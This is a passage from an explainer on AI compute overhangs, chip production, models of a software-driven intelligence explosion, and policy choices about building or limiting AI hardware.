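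The idea appeared in OpenAI's 2023 strategy for developing AGI, its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *Planning for AGI and beyond* favored a gradual transition, which would give people and institutions time to see what was happening, adapt and regulate. Many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They expected an early arrival to slow later improvement, partly "due to less of a compute overhang", as quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong.

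*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, so the later AGI arrives, the more chips will be available to run it. It also argues that time is more useful once powerful systems exist, because researchers can then study the systems that worry them instead of guessing. Reaching AGI some years sooner might therefore be worthwhile if the change is slower when it comes.

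People use "overhang" to mean several different things. *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposes using it for the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which can be roughly measured. By the earlier estimates, a developer who could rent all the world's AI chips could make a leading December 2026 training run almost 30 times larger. Most of those chips are already in use, but their owners can switch them from running chatbots to training a new model much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

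The gap is even wider for running a finished model. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* thinks this is much of what people mean by "overhang". The reader guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that about eight can run one copy, so the training hardware could run 1,250 copies. Tripling a model's size multiplies the computing needed for training by nine but for running it by only three, so the hardware used to train the larger model could run 3,750 copies of it.

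That defeats an older hope that if the smartest AIs needed nearly all the world's hardware to run, no single breakthrough could release thousands of them at once. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* describes this hope on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page rejects racing ahead as suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems, meaning how to make them reliably pursue what people intend.

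### Using chips or making them

Companies can reduce an overhang by using more of their chips for leading models, or by adding chips more slowly. Building more chips increases it unless their use for leading models grows at least as fast. After Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, a commenter in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* asked why someone who worried about an overhang would want to speed up chip production.

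One possible answer is that training runs are growing faster than the stock of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold in 2027 and the stock grows 2.6-fold, as projected earlier, the possible scale-up falls from almost 30-fold to about 15-fold. But if nobody added chips in 2027 and the largest run were the same size, the possible scale-up would fall to less than sixfold. Adding chips therefore leaves a larger overhang than adding none, even though the overhang shrinks in both cases.

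Chips also age, which keeps a backlog from growing forever, but this limit takes effect slowly because most of the world's AI chips are new. If sales stopped at the end of 2027 with 103 million H100-equivalents in place, and every chip lasted five years, about 85% of that capacity would still be working three years later.

A better reply is that demand for AI drives chip production. Sales of AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. If governments paused AI development, buyers would have less reason to order chips, so the backlog might grow much more slowly than today's sales suggest. This also weakens OpenAI's case for an early start, because developing AI quickly while chips were scarce attracted the money that expanded chip production.

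### After a pause

The overhang argument applies most directly to a limit on training runs. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that a moratorium on large runs would enlarge the overhang. According to AI Impacts, a jump would follow only if the limit ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and only if developers could then catch up to where they would have been without it.

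Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because they learn from each training run how to do the next one. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the same team did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause would also deprive them of revenue, investment and AI tools that could have helped with their research. But they might partly catch up, and a jump through the most dangerous levels of ability would leave little time for testing.

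*Against argument from overhang risk* contains a dispute about how large such a jump could be. One writer treats a hardware shortage as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. Another replies that chips would keep improving during the pause, and that if each generation is four times as good as the last, three generations in three years would give 64 times as much computing for the same money. At the measured rate of improvement for AI chips, 49% a year, a dollar would buy only about 3.3 times as much after three years.

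A sudden building boom is also unlikely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the second phase of the Colossus cluster used nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would probably cost at least $10 trillion, with uncertain returns. A rapid jump would therefore have to rely mostly on chips companies had already installed, so the size of the existing stock matters more.

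### A million researchers and one cluster

AI capabilities might jump even without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Better methods would produce AIs that are better at research, and those AIs would find still better methods, so progress could keep accelerating.

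Sceptics reply that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments take computing. A million AI researchers who shared one cluster would spend most of their time waiting to use it. The researchers would also need more experiments for each discovery as good ideas became harder to find.

Economists can describe this dispute with a standard formula, in which *K* is the computing available for research and *L* is the amount of research labour, human or AI. Both equal 1 today:

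**speed of progress = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)**

The parameter ρ sets how well labour can replace computing. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above 2^(−1 ÷ ρ) while computing stays fixed. Economists often express this parameter as an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
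|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 32× | no limit |

Using an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, researchers at Epoch AI concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

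Tom Davidson, whose forecasting model appeared earlier, answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues became as good as the best one.

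Davidson also argues that better methods let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and better methods don't let a company run more of those. Davidson replies that the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world's chips could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet methods kept improving.

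That is a good reply to the claim that progress needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, but it is weaker against the broader claim that progress needs growing amounts of computing. This is because experiments grew much larger over those ten years, even if they shrank relative to the largest models, and the study of algorithmic progress described earlier suggests that some methods deliver their full benefit only at large scale.

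Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would make computing a serious limit only late in the process. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI developers will at some point gain the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year from better software alone. Even a 10% chance would matter a great deal for safety, but the estimate rests largely on judgment.

### Twenty-seven observations

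Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies. Their model of research is

**yearly gain in *A* = constant × *A*^φ × *F*^λ**

where *A* is the quality of the methods and *F* is research effort, which combines labour and computing much as in the formula above. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

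Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If labour can easily replace computing, progress becomes explosive, because φ + λ is more than 1. If labour and computing are complements, φ alone would have to exceed 1, so progress doesn't become explosive. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, since progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is based on the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If computing can easily replace labour, a company should buy much more computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of chips. A 1% rise in relative wages was associated with about 2.6% more computing per employee, so the two looked like good substitutes.

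Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of computing with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of these large experiments rose faster than wages.

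Neither figure is a sound basis for policy. Each comes from 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI found that experiments took more computing than anything else at OpenAI in 2024, which casts doubt on the ratio even for that company.

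Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, conclude that the data and assumptions on both sides are less reliable than most people realize. More theory alone is unlikely to settle the debate, but experiments could help. For example, a company could give similar research teams very different amounts of computing and compare their progress. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, notes that forecasters have no historical precedent for AI that improves itself.

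### 88% of code changes

AI companies have begun to report how much AI speeds up their own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

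Automation on that scale could leave the overall pace almost unchanged. If AI did 12% of the work instantly and people did the other 88% at their old speed, the work would go roughly 1 ÷ 0.88 = 1.14 times as fast. This estimate leaves out any help AI gives with the remaining changes, which could raise the figure, and all the research that isn't coding, which could lower it. Google's finding is consistent with the view that experiments limit progress, since faster coding doesn't make a training run finish sooner, but it is equally consistent with a shortage of human attention.

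On November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He also credited investments the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier, according to *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (موريس, 2026), the Arabic edition of a Financial Times interview. His job includes helping settle disputes over Google's scarce AI chips.

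Both statements can be true. AI may have contributed a good deal to recent models without raising the overall pace above its earlier trend, or its contribution may have grown after Google wrote the October report. The report is the better evidence because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement and has an incentive to promote the lab's progress.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to figures it published (Fortune, 2026). This is a sign that they are using more computing. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Human attention may be the main limit on research now, but chips could replace it if agents keep making experiments easier to set up. OpenAI quickly reused the computing freed from its Astra models in August, which suggests that its researchers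 were already short of chips.

### Faster, slower or with conditions

The best safety argument for building hardware faster assumes that companies will develop dangerous AI whatever cautious people do. Safety researchers would then need computing to test the systems and find ways to control them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If research labour can easily replace computing, a chip shortage would do little to stop AI progress from accelerating but could still limit safety testing. This argument supports reserving computing for safety work more than a general build-out, because companies can use new chips for anything. Reserving 1% of the chips projected for 2027 would provide the equivalent of about 630,000 H100s, nearly as much computing as the New Carlisle data centre.

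The case for building more slowly is strongest if labour and computing are complements. The maximum speed in the table then rises in proportion to the computing available for research. With ρ at −0.4, unlimited AI labour could make progress about 6 times as fast with today's chips, and about 15 times if research computing grew 2.6-fold. Slower construction would hold that limit down without leaving a backlog of chips for later. AI Impacts says the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that make computing more expensive.

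Fewer chips would also make rules easier to enforce. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, less than a thousandth of the stock projected for the end of 2026, and such a run becomes harder to spot as the stock grows. But slower construction in one country could let developers elsewhere take the lead. Slower construction would also give little protection if labour can replace computing. Safeguards would then have to apply to automated research, and Forethought recommends putting them in place before companies automate research.

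Governments could instead let companies build hardware but set conditions on its use. In 2023 OpenAI suggested independent audits, government insight into large training runs and, for the most advanced developers, an agreement to limit the growth of computing used for new models. Limiting training runs but not chip sales could let an overhang build up. Suppose a government froze the size of the largest run at the end of 2026 while chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The world's stock of chips would grow about 6.5-fold in two years. If the freeze then ended, a developer with the same share of the chips could almost immediately carry out a run about 6.5 times as large.

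A ceiling that rose 2.5-fold each year would avoid nearly all of that jump, but it would slow progress much less. AI Impacts prefers a gradually rising ceiling, or safety tests for each large run, to a fixed ceiling that expires. A later government could still repeal any of these rules in a day, and the chips would remain. A government that doubts its rules will last therefore has more reason to limit construction as well, and it has to decide about two years before a data centre would open.
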